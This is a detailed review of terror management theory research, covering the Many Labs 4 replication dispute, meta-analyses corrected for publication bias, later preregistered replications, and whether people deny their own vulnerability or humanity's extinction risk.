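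Hart explains this with what he calls the security system. People draw a sense of security from close relationships, self-esteem and a worldview that makes sense of things. Any serious threat, including one to their health, causes insecurity, which he defines as "apprehension and anxiety about personal vulnerability." They compensate by strengthening whichever source of security they can. Someone who has lost a job may turn to their family, and someone who feels rejected may become more patriotic. Death is probably the greatest threat, because it endangers all three sources at once. That also makes it very hard to study, because no topic unrelated to death threatens everything people care about.

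On this account, a medical test could make people defensive even if the illness were not fatal. This fits the experiments in which people deceived themselves about their intelligence or the future quality of their skin. It fits less well with Cooper and colleagues' finding that beliefs about precautions affected people's intentions when they thought about skin cancer but not dental care. Hart would expect a threat to the teeth to have some effect, though perhaps a weaker one.

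Several rival theories hold that people become defensive when something violates their expectations. Hart objects that, on these theories, a patient who expected cancer should become defensive on learning that the tumor is benign. Some experiments do find signs of stress after pleasant surprises, so the objection isn't decisive. Hart argues that people often defend what they want to be true, even when they expect something else. If he is right, hope probably explains some of the extra waiting in the enzyme test.

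Hart's review gives further reason to doubt that death is the cause. Researchers who measure how easily death words come to mind rarely check whether other unpleasant words do too. In one of Hart's unpublished experiments, with over 100 people per group, a reminder of death made death words come to mind only slightly more easily, and the difference was not statistically significant. Negative words unrelated to death showed the same trend. Hart knew of only one study, with 26 participants, in which the rise in death thoughts statistically accounted for a change in defensiveness.

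The main weakness of Hart's account is its breadth. If any threat can set off any defense, and personality and circumstances determine which one people use, it is hard to predict what a particular person will do. Another weakness is that most of his evidence concerns indirect defenses, such as praising one's own group. He assumes that people respond more directly to threats they are conscious of, but he cites few experiments in which a threat other than death made people lower their estimate of a danger.

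### How much of the denial claim stands without death?

The best-supported part of the claim is that people ask for more evidence before they accept bad news about their health. They did so in the enzyme test without first writing about death, though some of the extra caution may be rational. There is much less evidence that a frightening warning makes people believe they are safer than they previously thought. Ratings of "below average" can't establish this, and studies of fear appeals mostly measured attitudes and plans, which on average moved toward the advice.

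None of this evidence shows that fear of death is the cause. Researchers could test this directly by giving people a made-up figure for their own risk of an illness, high for some and low for others, and asking them to estimate that risk before and after. Half would be told about a fatal illness, and half about one that is painful and permanent but not fatal. If fear of death drives denial, people should resist the high figure more when the illness is fatal. If they resisted it equally for both illnesses, Hart's account would fit better. If they raised their estimates by about as much as the evidence warranted, there would be little denial to explain.

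## Did the mortality salience effect survive Many Labs 4?

Many Labs 4 did not reproduce the effect. Psychologists at 18 American universities repeated a 1994 experiment with more than 2,000 people, and thinking about death barely changed how participants judged a critic of the United States. Defenders of terror management theory replied that the project had analyzed the wrong laboratories, but the analysis they prefer includes too few people to show much about whether the effect exists.

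### The experiment from 1994

In the original experiment, Greenberg, Pyszczynski, Solomon and two colleagues had some American participants imagine their own death and others imagine watching television. Howard, Alvarez and colleagues, who took part in Many Labs 4, call this reminder of death subtle. Participants then rated two essay writers, one who praised the United States and one who criticized it. Those who had thought about death preferred the pro-American writer by a wider margin.

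Many Labs 4 measured this preference by subtracting each participant's average rating of the critic from their average rating of the admirer. Someone who rates the admirer 7 and the critic 4 scores 3.

Richard Klein, Kate Ratliff and their colleagues ran Many Labs 4 mainly to find out whether replications fail because the people running them lack expertise, not to test terror management theory. They needed a finding that would probably replicate but was thought to depend on "tricks of the trade", and experts on it who would help. According to the Center for Open Science, these requirements often conflicted, and the team settled on the 1994 experiment after consulting the psychologists most associated with the theory.

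### Advice from the original authors

The team randomly assigned about half the labs to work "in-house". These labs knew which study to repeat but couldn't ask experts for help, so they designed their own versions, essentially from the published description. The other labs, called "author-advised", all followed one procedure, which the team had developed through long exchanges with several of the original authors.

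If expertise matters, the labs advised by the original authors should have found a larger effect than the other labs. They did not, and neither group found a clear effect, so the team could not determine whether expertise matters.

The original authors also said the test should work best among people who are white, were born in the United States, and rate their American identity at 7 or more on a nine-point scale, because people defend a worldview only if they hold it. Klein and his colleagues therefore analyzed the data three times: with everyone who answered all the questions, with only white, US-born participants, and with only those who also identified strongly as American. They applied the last two rules only to the author-advised labs, because many in-house labs hadn't collected the information.

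The strictest analysis is much less strict than it sounds. *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, a reanalysis of the project's data by Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, reports that 846 of the 1,070 participants in the published version came from in-house labs, where nobody had screened them. Only about a third of the author-advised participants met all the requirements, and the proportion in the other labs may have been similar. An effect confined to strongly patriotic, white, US-born people would be hard to detect in such a mixed sample.

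### The result, and the people behind it

Across all the labs in the analysis, the reminder of death increased the preference for the pro-American writer by 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.03 to 0.17. If you picked one person at random from each group, the person reminded of death would show the stronger preference about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the reminder had no effect. Even at the top of the margin, the figure would be about 55 percent.

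Accounts of the project give different numbers of labs and participants because Klein and his colleagues changed their analysis between the preprint and the published article.

| Stage | Labs | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who took part | 21 | 2,281 |
| 2019 preprint | 21 | 2,220 |
| Article published in 2022 | 17 | 1,550 |

In the 2019 preprint of Many Labs 4, the Center for Open Science team included all 21 labs. For the published article, the team left out labs with fewer than 60 participants and everyone tested before February 15, 2017, the date they registered their plan. The date rule alone removed 566 people, nearly all from in-house labs that had started early.

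The 0.07 figure almost certainly belongs to the smaller set. With 1,550 people in two equal groups, the margin of error should be about ±0.10, which is the margin the article gives. With 2,220 people, it should be about ±0.08. Hoogeveen and colleagues' meta-analysis is consistent with this, with estimates of 0.06 for the 17 labs and 0.03 for all 21.

The 21 "labs" are samples from 18 universities, because Pace University and the universities of Kansas and Wisconsin each ran both versions of the study.

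The combined score might have hidden an effect on ratings of one of the two writers, for example if people disliked the critic more but felt no differently about the admirer. Klein analyzed the two ratings separately in *ML4 Supplemental Results in rMarkdown* and found no significant effect on either, whichever participants he included. Whether a lab had received advice also did not matter for either rating.

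Klein also found little or no variation between labs beyond what chance would produce. He takes this as a sign that differences between samples, or in the experimenters' knowledge of the theory, are unlikely to matter. That is reasonable for large differences in effect, but a lab with 90 participants has a margin of error of about 0.4, so labs whose true effects differed by 0.1 or 0.2 would look much the same as labs with identical ones. The comparison between advised and unadvised labs has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the original authors' advice could increase the effect by that much without the project detecting it.

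### The Trump election

The labs collected data between September 2016 and May 2017, before and after Donald Trump's election as president. At least one original author told the team they wouldn't run the study at such a time. The worry is plausible, since an essay praising America may not have comforted a student dismayed by the result.

The author-advised labs, which give the theory its best chance, tested almost nobody before February 15, 2017. Trump had taken office by then, so the campaign can't explain their results, though the mood of early 2017 might. The early data came from in-house labs. Including those participants moves Hoogeveen and colleagues' main estimate from 0.02 to 0.01 (when they also include the smallest labs). That doesn't suggest that dates mattered much, although all the data come from one unusual academic year.

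If the political climate can eliminate the effect, supporters of the theory need to predict which climates will do so. Researchers have treated worldview defense as a general human tendency in hundreds of experiments.

### The defenders' reply

Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski, one of the theory's founders, criticized the preprint in 2020 because Klein and his colleagues had not followed their own registered plan. They read the plan as requiring at least 40 people in each group, or 80 per lab, and excluding labs that fell short. When they analyzed only the author-advised labs that had reached this number, they found a significant effect in the direction the theory predicts.

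The critics were partly right. The plan required each lab to test at least 60 people to be counted. The preprint failed to apply this rule, and the published article corrected the mistake. But according to Hoogeveen and colleagues, the plan gives 80 people as a target and never as a reason to leave a lab out. The plan also doesn't provide for an analysis of the author-advised labs alone.

The dispute over whether the minimum should be 60 or 80 people makes no difference for the author-advised labs, because the same seven of the nine, with 699 people in total, meet either minimum. The published article includes all seven labs and all but one of those people, so Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski's result depends on leaving out the in-house labs.

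There is a fair argument for excluding the labs that improvised their own procedures. If the effect depends on delicate procedures, those labs may have run the experiment badly. But the team had built the project to test this idea by comparing those labs with the others, and it found no difference. Excluding the improvising labs after seeing the results assumes a difference that the comparison did not find.

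Leaving out small labs is harder to justify. A small sample makes a lab's estimate less precise but does not make it too low, and a meta-analysis already gives that estimate less weight. The only good reason for excluding these labs would be evidence that they ran the study carelessly.

The influence of the size rule is easy to see among the people who, according to the original authors, should show the mortality salience effect most clearly. The author-advised labs tested 272 white, US-born participants who identified strongly as American. Hoogeveen and colleagues estimate the effect in this group at 0.05 standard deviations, or 0.18 without the two smallest labs. Those labs contributed only 47 people, whose effect must have been very roughly −0.6 to change the estimate that much. The margin of error for 47 people is nearly that large, so their negative result could easily be noise, but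 the higher estimate depends on excluding them.

Small samples also weaken the case that the effect is real. If its true size were 0.18, an analysis of 225 people would be significant only about a quarter of the time, and only when chance had pushed the estimate well above 0.18. A significant result from so few people is therefore weak evidence that an effect exists and a poor estimate of its size.

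### Forty-five ways to analyze the data

Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski's reply raised the question of how much the conclusion depends on which participants and labs are included. Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues answered it in *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020) by running the analysis under many different inclusion rules. Hoogeveen and colleagues later extended this approach to the published data.

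Their approach is called a multiverse analysis. They listed five choices that an analyst has to make:

- which participants to include (the three sets above)
- how many people a lab must have tested (no minimum, 60 or 80)
- whether to use all labs or only the author-advised ones
- whether to drop people tested before the plan was registered
- whether to apply the rules about birth, race and identity to the in-house labs too

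These choices can be combined in 72 ways, but some combinations select exactly the same people, which leaves 45 different data sets.

For each one, they calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another. If the data are ten times as probable when there is no effect as when there is one, the Bayes factor is 10 to 1 against the effect. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should then put the chance of no effect at about 91 percent. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can distinguish evidence that an effect is absent from a lack of evidence.

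They also used a hierarchical model, which analyzes all the participants at once while keeping track of which lab each came from. The model pulls extreme results from small labs toward the average, because such results are more likely to be noise. The decision whether to include the small labs therefore matters less.

The table shows results for the analyses each side prefers. The last column compares "no effect" with "the same positive effect in every lab".

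| Who is in the analysis | Participants | Estimated effect | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published article: everyone | 1,544 | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) | 5.4 to 1 against |
| Published article: strictest rule | 1,070 | 0.05 (−0.11 to 0.21) | 4.5 to 1 against |
| Chatard and co-authors: everyone | 699 | 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.28) | 2.2 to 1 against |
| Chatard and co-authors: white, US-born | 378 | 0.14 (−0.11 to 0.39) | about even |
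| Chatard and co-authors: strictest rule | 225 | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.49) | 1.3 to 1 in favor |
| Hoogeveen and colleagues: everyone | 2,211 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) | 10.3 to 1 against |
| Hoogeveen and colleagues: white, US-born | 983 | −0.04 (−0.20 to 0.12) | 14 to 1 against |
| Hoogeveen and colleagues: strictest rule | 272 | 0.05 (−0.22 to 0.32) | 2.8 to 1 against |

In Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski's preferred labs, the effect is larger the more closely the participants match the people the theory describes. A supporter could reasonably find this encouraging, but the margins of error are wide and all include zero. The pattern also disappears when Hoogeveen and colleagues include the other labs and apply the same rules to them.

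Of the 45 analyses, 43 gave evidence against the effect, with Bayes factors from 1.3 to 17. The other two gave evidence for it, with Bayes factors below 2, and each used less than half the data.

These 45 analyses aren't independent, because they reuse the same participants in different combinations. If the full data came out low by chance, most of the analyses would too. The multiverse shows that Klein and his colleagues didn't get their result by choosing convenient rules, but it can't correct a problem shared by every lab, such as a reminder of death that was too weak.

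A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect one expected. Hoogeveen and colleagues' main analysis assumed that the effect, if real, would be around 0.4 standard deviations. When they assumed about 0.2, the evidence against the effect fell from 5.4:1 to 2.9:1 in the published data and from 10.3:1 to 5.3:1 in the full data. Across four sets of assumptions, 12 of 180 analyses favored the effect, all somewhat weakly. Many Labs 4 is therefore good evidence against a moderate effect but much weaker evidence against a tiny one.

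Supporters of the theory might accept a tiny effect, but most of the earlier studies would then be weak evidence for it. An experiment with two groups needs about 970 people in total to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.18 standard deviations, and about 6,400 to detect one of 0.07. Even if the effect is 0.18, a typical study of 80 people would detect it only about one time in eight. As Hoogeveen and colleagues put it, most past studies would have been "vastly underpowered". Decades of mostly positive results would then need another explanation, such as researchers leaving failed studies unpublished.

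### Do multisite studies miss real effects?

Roy Baumeister, a social psychologist, has debated terror management theorists for more than thirty years. He still believes in the mortality salience effect because his laboratory has found it over a dozen times. He and his co-authors ask why Many Labs 4, a large study with help from the original investigators, failed to find the effect if it is real and fraud is rare.

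This testimony deserves some weight because Baumeister has no stake in the theory being right. He accepts that reminders of death change people's judgments but disputes the theory's explanation. A project spread over many labs might also miss a real effect. An experimenter who has run a procedure for years knows how to get students to take it seriously, but a student hurrying through a session for course credit may write two careless sentences about death and feel nothing.

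But a dozen successes are hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts failed. If the true effect were 0.18, a lab running experiments with 80 people would need about a hundred attempts to get a dozen significant results. So Baumeister's record doesn't fit a tiny effect either. Perhaps the effect is much larger in his laboratory than in the 21 samples of Many Labs 4, for reasons that nobody has identified. Or perhaps his experiments measured several outcomes or compared several subgroups, which would make a significant result by chance more likely. A registered study in his own laboratory could distinguish between these explanations.

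Carelessness is also a less convincing explanation than it first seems. In the large replication by Rife et al., which ran in many labs, students who had written about death produced slightly more death words, so these projects can detect at least some effects of the reminder. If the problem were inattentive students tested by researchers unfamiliar with the method, the author-advised labs should have done better, unless the advice left out whatever matters. The Center for Open Science acknowledges that Many Labs 4 may have failed to capture the relevant expertise, but adds that a researcher should be able to repeat an experiment from its published description.

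Replication Index, a researcher's blog, makes a related objection to blaming failed multisite studies on small differences between labs. If such differences can remove an effect, the effect is "fragile by definition." Terror management theorists have applied worldview defense to prejudice and reactions to terrorism, where nobody controls the wording or the timing. An effect that needs an expert to produce it could still be real, but it would explain much less behavior outside the laboratory.

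Large replication projects can fail for uninteresting reasons, and the best answer is to show the effect under conditions its supporters accept beforehand. Klein and his colleagues call for such a study, with predictions and analyses fixed in advance. It would also be a fair test of Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski's claim. Researchers could recruit about a thousand white, US-born Americans who identify strongly with their country, use only the author-advised procedure, and see whether an effect of 0.18 appears.

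### What the result means for denial

Worldview defense is a distal defense, so by the time participants judged the two writers, they should have finished suppressing the thought of death or persuading themselves that they were safe. Many Labs 4 didn't measure how long participants expected to live or how likely they thought they were to fall ill, so it could not have detected denial of vulnerability.

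Denial of vulnerability and worldview defense could each exist without the other. People might tell themselves "I'm young and healthy" while thinking about death, feel reassured, and have no further need to defend their country. According to the theory, such reassurance doesn't remove the deeper problem, but that is a claim about distal defense, which is the part of the theory in doubt. Counting the absence of worldview defense as a sign that denial is working would be a mistake, because either result would then support the theory.

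The null result indirectly weakens the case for denial. Many Labs 4 tried to replicate a worldview defense finding by the same psychologists who ran most of the experiments on denial. They had far more evidence for worldview defense than for denial, so if worldview defense doesn't appear in a large study, readers should be less confident that denial of vulnerability would.

The claim that thinking about death makes people dislike a critic of their country deserves more doubt than the claim that it makes them deny their vulnerability. The first effect would be odd, and there is little reason to expect it apart from the theory. It's much less odd that someone thinking about death would want to hear that they are likely to live a long time. Ditto and Lopez found that people also ask for more evidence before accepting other kinds of unwelcome news, which makes some denial plausible whether or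 not a reminder of death increases it.

The Many Labs 4 result matters more for suppression, which Greenberg and his colleagues proposed to explain the delay in worldview defense. If worldview defense doesn't reliably appear after a delay, suppression has no pattern to explain. People may still suppress thoughts of death, but the evidence would have to come from experiments that look for suppression directly, such as those with a memory task.

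The Many Labs 4 result also weakens the best experimental evidence on the timing of denial, the 2000 paper in which Greenberg, Arndt and colleagues reported immediate denial and delayed worldview defense. Many Labs 4 tested for the delayed response in a much larger sample and found almost no effect. Anyone who relies on the 2000 paper for the immediate response has to explain why that finding should hold up when the other hasn't.

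## What do the other replications and the meta-analyses show?

Many Labs 4 repeated one experiment, and supporters of terror management theory can point to hundreds of others. On average, the published experiments found a large effect of mortality salience. Estimates that allow for unpublished failures are much smaller, and some are close to zero. Almost all the individual teams that repeated such experiments with larger samples found no effect.

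### The average of 277 experiments

Burke, Martens and Faucher pooled 277 experiments in *Two decades of terror management theory* (2010) and found an average correlation of 0.35 between a reminder of death and the response the theory predicts. This is equivalent to a difference of 0.75 standard deviations, which is the figure *Do salient social norms moderate mortality salience effects* reports. Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022) give 0.82 in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*. The higher figure may come from converting each study's correlation before averaging, which gives large effects more weight. Both figures are more than ten times the Many Labs 4 estimate.

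Burke, Martens and Faucher saw no sign that selective publication had inflated their average. Yen and Cheng reanalyzed the same studies in 2013 and did find signs of bias, at least in one American team's experiments, which regularly reported above-average effects. They also found larger effects in American samples (a correlation of 0.41) than in European and Israeli ones (0.30) or Asian ones (0.26). The American average presumably includes that team's results, so the gap could reflect who ran the experiments rather than who took part in them. Another possible explanation is that East Asians fear death less than Westerners do, as some psychologists think.

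### How selective publication inflates an average

Small experiments give noisy estimates, which are statistically significant only when they are large. From the data in the 2010 meta-analysis, Sætrevik and Sjåstad calculated that the median experiment had about 23 people per condition. With two groups of that size, a difference has to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be significant.

If the true effect were 0.2, about one experiment in ten would produce a significant result in the predicted direction, and the average effect in those experiments would be about 0.7. If journals published only those, a meta-analysis would find an effect more than three times too large. If the true effect were zero, only one experiment in 40 would produce such a result, but the average effect in those experiments would still be about 0.7. An average of 0.75 in a field of small experiments is therefore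 weak evidence of how large the true effect is, or even that there is one.

Unpublished failures alone are unlikely to explain the published results. If there were no effect and all 277 experiments were lucky successes, researchers would have had to run about 11,000 experiments to get them. They would have needed far fewer if they could choose among several ways of analyzing each one.

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing enough people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, they need roughly this many people in each group:

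n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

A result must reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the extra 0.84 raises the chance of reaching that threshold from 50 to 80 percent. The table applies the formula to the 2010 average, to the 0.14 that Many Labs 4 found among white, US-born participants in the labs that defenders of the theory prefer, and to Many Labs 4's overall result of 0.07.

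| True effect (d) | People needed per group | Chance of detecting it with 23 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 28 | about 70% |
| 0.14 | 800 | about 8% |
| 0.07 | 3,200 | about 6% |

A typical experiment was therefore about the right size to detect an effect as large as the published average, but far too small to detect one like the Many Labs 4 result. Its chance of detecting an effect that small was 6 percent, barely above the 5 percent of experiments that produce a significant result when there is no effect. Even if the effect were 0.75, about three in ten of these experiments should have failed to produce a significant result.

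### Correcting the 2010 average

Researchers can look for selective publication by plotting each experiment's effect against its margin of error. The plot should look like a symmetrical funnel, because small experiments tend to miss the true effect by wide margins in both directions. If researchers publish only successes, the small experiments with small or negative effects will be missing from the plot.

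Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019), in *Are we truly special and unique?*, plotted the 2010 data this way and found the funnel lopsided (p = .039). More tellingly, the most common result was one that only just reached significance. They then fitted a selection model, which estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published and adjusts the average to compensate. The adjustment reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.22, which is equivalent to an effect of about 0.45 standard deviations. *Do salient social norms moderate mortality salience effects* cites another reanalysis of the same data, which gave 0.61 with a liberal correction and 0.32 with a conservative one.

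All these estimates are well above zero. Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues point out that a funnel plot can also be lopsided for reasons other than bias. For example, researchers might use smaller samples when they have good reason to expect a large effect.

### What the p-values show

Researchers usually count a result as significant when its p-value is below .05. P-curve is a method that uses only the significant p-values and examines how they are spread out. If there is no effect, they are spread evenly, so one in five will be below .01. If there is an effect, very small p-values are more common. When studies have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, about 74 percent of the significant p-values will be below .01, and when they have a 25 percent chance, about 39 percent will be. Nonsignificant results that researchers never published don't affect the analysis, because it doesn't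 use them.

Benjamin, Chen and colleagues (2019) reported in a conference poster, *Using P-Curve to Find Evidential Value in the Terror Management Literature*, that the field's p-values were evidence of a real effect, but a much smaller one than psychologists had believed. In an expanded analysis, *Managing the terror of publication bias*, Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) applied p-curve and several other methods to between 643 and 825 studies.

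According to Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), the p-curve analysis put the studies' average chance of detecting an effect at 25 percent, with a margin of error from 21 to 29. With an average of about 28 people per group, that corresponds to an effect size of roughly 0.34, less than half the 2010 average.

P-curve assumes that every study had about the same chance of success, which is unlikely when the studies measured everything from patriotism to shopping. A related method, z-curve, lets the chance vary. It put the average chance of success for published significant results at 19 percent, meaning that about one in five would succeed again if repeated exactly. It estimated the average for all the studies that researchers ran, including unpublished ones, at 8 percent, with a margin of error from 5 to 17 percent.

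The lower limit of 5 percent is the rate that chance alone would produce. So p-curve suggests that at least some of the effects are real, while z-curve can't rule out that none are. Chen and colleagues note that independent researchers have tested z-curve less thoroughly than the other methods. Replication Index, whose author advocates z-curve, replies that it has been tested extensively in simulations.

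### One set of studies, several answers

Chen and colleagues' other methods gave estimates that were even further apart. Their selection model gave an average effect of 0.36 standard deviations. They also fitted a regression line through the results of small and large studies and extended it to an imaginary study with no margin of error. That gave −0.11, which would mean that reminders of death have a slight effect in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. This method tends to underestimate effects when researchers have both left failed studies unpublished and analyzed their data flexibly, as they probably did in this field.

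Chen and colleagues attribute the conflict to the methods' different assumptions. They conclude that some of the studies detected real effects, although the effects vary greatly and many individual findings may be spurious.

Replication Index's *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses* offers a more mundane explanation. It claims that Chen and colleagues entered F statistics as t statistics when they calculated effect sizes. When an experiment compares two groups, F is the square of t. With 28 people per group, a t of 2.2 gives an effect size of about 0.59, but entering the corresponding F of 4.84 as t gives about 1.29. The p-curve and z-curve analyses used separately coded data without this problem. The table compares the published averages with those Replication Index calculated from that data.

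| Method | Chen and colleagues | Replication Index |
|---|---|---|
| Selection model | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Regression | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| z-curve | not used for effect size | 0.12 |

The three new estimates agree reasonably well, which is some evidence for the claim. A z-curve analysis of both sets of data on the Replication Index blog also gave 0.63 with the suspect coding and 0.12 with the other. But this is a reanalysis by one blogger who had already rejected the theory. The lower figures are provisional until somebody else checks the coding, which they could do in an afternoon because Chen and colleagues shared their data.

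The dispute affects how many participants future studies need. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to assume a correlation of 0.18, or about 0.36 standard deviations, and to recruit 200 people per group. With that sample, researchers would have about a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.36, but only about a 40 percent chance of detecting one of 0.17. If the true effect is 0.17, many of them would report another failed replication.

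### Does the effect depend on which norm people have in mind?

The average effect could be small even if the effect is large under certain conditions. According to one well-developed proposal, reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. In one experiment, a reminder of death made people's attitudes more pacifist, but only if they had first done a word puzzle that brought pacifism to mind. The proposal could explain why reminders of death have seemed to make people more generous in some experiments and more aggressive in others. It also makes the theory easier to test, because researchers can use the norm to predict how people will respond.

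*Do salient social norms moderate mortality salience effects*, which Brian Burke, who led the 2010 meta-analysis, co-wrote, pooled 64 tests of this idea. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations before correction for selective publication and between −0.36 and 0.15 after it, depending on the method. Several of the corrected estimates were not significantly different from zero. The idea may still be right, but the existing experiments can't show that it is.

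Corrections like these can only estimate what selective publication removed. A new experiment with a fixed plan and a large sample avoids the problem.

### Replications by single teams

Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues repeated a 2001 experiment run by a group that included the theory's founders. In the original, students who had written about death gave higher ratings to an essay arguing that humans are unlike other animals. The effect was 1.13 standard deviations, but the two groups had only 20 people in total. Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues used the same procedure with 128 students in Barcelona. Those who had written about death rated the essay 5.84 out of nine on average, compared with 5.67 for those who had written about dental pain.

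The journal accepted the Barcelona article before its reviewers saw the results, so the failed replication could not have affected its decision. But the team registered its plan only after analyzing the data, so the registration can't rule out flexible analysis.

Sætrevik and Sjåstad registered both experiments before collecting data. In the first, 100 Norwegian students wrote about death or toothache and later rated one essay praising Norway and another criticizing it. In the second, 784 Americans recruited online did the same with the traditional essays about the United States. In both, people who had written about death preferred the patriotic essay very slightly less than the others did. The American experiment had about an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2.

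In a 2021 registered report, Schindler and his colleagues tested about 1,700 people in three experiments, two in the laboratory and one online with 1,356 participants. They found no evidence of worldview defense, and the combined effect across the three experiments was small and not significant.

The next table shows the results that can be compared directly. The margins for Sætrevik and Sjåstad's experiments are calculated from the group sizes.

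| Replication | Participants | Effect (d) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona, essay on human uniqueness | 128 | 0.09 | −0.26 to 0.44 |
| Norway, patriotic essays | 100 | −0.04 | −0.43 to 0.35 |
| United States, patriotic essays | 784 | −0.01 | −0.15 to 0.13 |

The Barcelona and Norwegian experiments are evidence against an effect of 0.75, but neither could rule out an effect of 0.3. The American experiment rules out nearly all effects above 0.13, but an effect of 0.07 would be fully consistent with its results.

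Treger and colleagues found the same in five American studies, two of which included the bail experiments. When they pooled the results, the effect was not significantly different from zero. They had designed the studies to build on the classic effect rather than to replicate it, for instance by testing whether a threatened sense of belonging explains it, so they are less likely to have been hoping for a failure.

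Treger and colleagues also wrongly describe a subgroup result from their first study as support for the idea that self-esteem reduces worldview defense. Among people who had written about death, those with higher self-esteem gave the critic of the United States lower ratings, which means more defense. The result did not appear in their second study.

Sætrevik and Sjåstad also got a result they hadn't predicted when they asked people how they would share a million-dollar lottery prize. They expected a reminder of death to make people more generous to friends and charities, since generosity might help them be remembered. In Norway, people who had written about death gave away more (23 percent compared with 17), but the difference wasn't significant. In the United States, they gave away significantly less (12.7 percent compared with 14.8). Sætrevik and Sjåstad point out that a supporter of the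 theory could call keeping the money a proximal defense against death, but they advise against treating a result nobody predicted as support.

### Delay, online samples and changed times

Defenders of the theory can argue that these experiments left out something the effect needs, usually a delay between the reminder and the essays. The Americans in Sætrevik and Sjåstad's experiment filled in the usual mood questionnaire during that interval, but they finished its 20 questions in about a minute, which is less than the two to six minutes that suppression is supposed to last. This is a fair criticism of the American experiment, but it doesn't apply to the Norwegian one, in which a color-naming task and two essays on democracy took up about ten minutes.

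The evidence doesn't clearly show that a delay is needed. In an earlier, preregistered version of *Managing the terror of publication bias*, the team found that studies with several delays had a better chance of detecting effects. But those studies may have differed in other ways, and Burke, Martens and Faucher reported effects in experiments with no delay task. Rife and colleagues found that death words came to mind less easily after a delay, which removes the main reason for expecting a delay to help. *Crisis conformity as affiliation defense under mortality salience* reports that people conformed more right after reading about a crisis, and classifies this as a new kind of proximal defense. If both immediate and delayed reactions support the theory, researchers can't excuse a failed replication by pointing to the lack of a delay unless they said beforehand which reaction to expect.

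Another reply is that people paid a few cents to take part online don't take a question about their own death seriously. Sætrevik and Sjåstad read all the answers and found that 98 percent were relevant. The participants also seem to have read the essays, because conservatives preferred the patriotic one much more strongly than liberals did. People can give a relevant answer without taking the question to heart, and an experimenter in the room may make the exercise feel more serious. But the replications in Barcelona and Norway, and two of Schindler's experiments, took place in person, and they failed too.

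Some psychologists wonder whether the effect depends on time and place. Reviewers of the Barcelona article suggested that Spaniards may fear death less than Americans do, or care less about being different from animals. Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues replied that their participants rated the essay almost exactly as the original American control group had. This answers the suggestion about animals but not the one about fear. Treger and colleagues mention changes in society as a possible reason for their own results.

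If the effect has faded, recent studies should provide weaker evidence for it than older ones, even after correction for selective publication. Neither of two analyses suggests a decline. Chen and colleagues found that studies published after 2011 were, if anything, slightly more likely to succeed, and Replication Index found that the year of publication made no difference after accounting for sample size. A decline would also be hard to reconcile with terror management theory. The theory traces the effect to a conflict between wanting to live and knowing that one will die, and people still face that conflict.

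### The successes

Some recent experiments have found the predicted effects. Robinson, Stubbings and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation Into the Unconscious Influence of Mortality Salience Upon Sentencing Decisions*, showed 303 people either death-related or neutral material too briefly for them to notice. Those shown the death-related material gave a hypothetical offender a harsher sentence. This fits the theory's account of hidden reminders, but it is one experiment with about 150 people per group, and a double-blind trial that used the same kind of hidden reminder found no effect on physical strength.

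*Mortality salience effects and status consumption*, a recent preregistered study with a large sample, found that reminding people of death did not directly make them more inclined to buy status products, although earlier research had suggested it would.

In *Psychologists Have Been Wrong About Death For 40 Years*, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht (2025) counts five preregistered replications that failed to find the basic effect. Steven Heine, a psychologist who co-wrote *Managing the terror of publication bias*, counts five preregistered studies that succeeded. Inzlicht objects that none of those five repeated an earlier experiment and that some tested ideas that don't depend on the theory. In one, people reminded of terrorism expressed more hostility toward Muslims, a result to be expected whether or not they fear death.

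Inzlicht's objection is reasonable, but preregistered successes are still some evidence, because fixing predictions in advance avoids the main problem with the older experiments. These studies show that some reminders of death, or of things that kill people, can change some judgments. To support the theory, they would also have to show that a comparably frightening topic unrelated to death has less effect.

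Inzlicht has been through a similar dispute about ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs out with use. He used to study it, and in 2015 he and his colleagues applied several statistical corrections to the literature and concluded that there might still be a small effect. A registered replication with over 2,000 people then found none, and he couldn't find it in his own laboratory either. He suspects that Heine is repeating his mistake, but admits that his own eagerness to declare theories dead may be distorting his judgment. Heine replied a week later on Inzlicht's blog, in a post titled *The Reports of Terror Management Theory's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*.

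## Does the end of humanity threaten people as their own death does?

Terror management theory implies that the end of humanity should threaten people as their own death does, because extinction would kill them and destroy whatever they hoped to leave behind. Few psychologists have tested this. In the closest experiments, people who believed in an immortal soul accepted an article predicting the end of humanity more readily than others did, and they resisted it more after thinking about their legacy.

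### Two different chances

The experiments on denial measured people's beliefs about their own lives, such as how long they would live or how vulnerable they were to COVID-19. The chance that humanity ends is a separate quantity, but the two are connected, because extinction would kill everyone alive at the time:

chance that I die = E + (1 − E) × D

Here E is the chance of extinction over some period, and D is the chance that I die of something else if humanity survives. Suppose a 30-year-old has a 10 percent chance of dying from ordinary causes by 60, and the chance of extinction by then is 5 percent. Their total chance of dying is 14.5 percent. If people bend their beliefs to feel safer, this person has a reason to underestimate E. An 85-year-old has almost no such reason over the same 30 years, because they will very probably die anyway.

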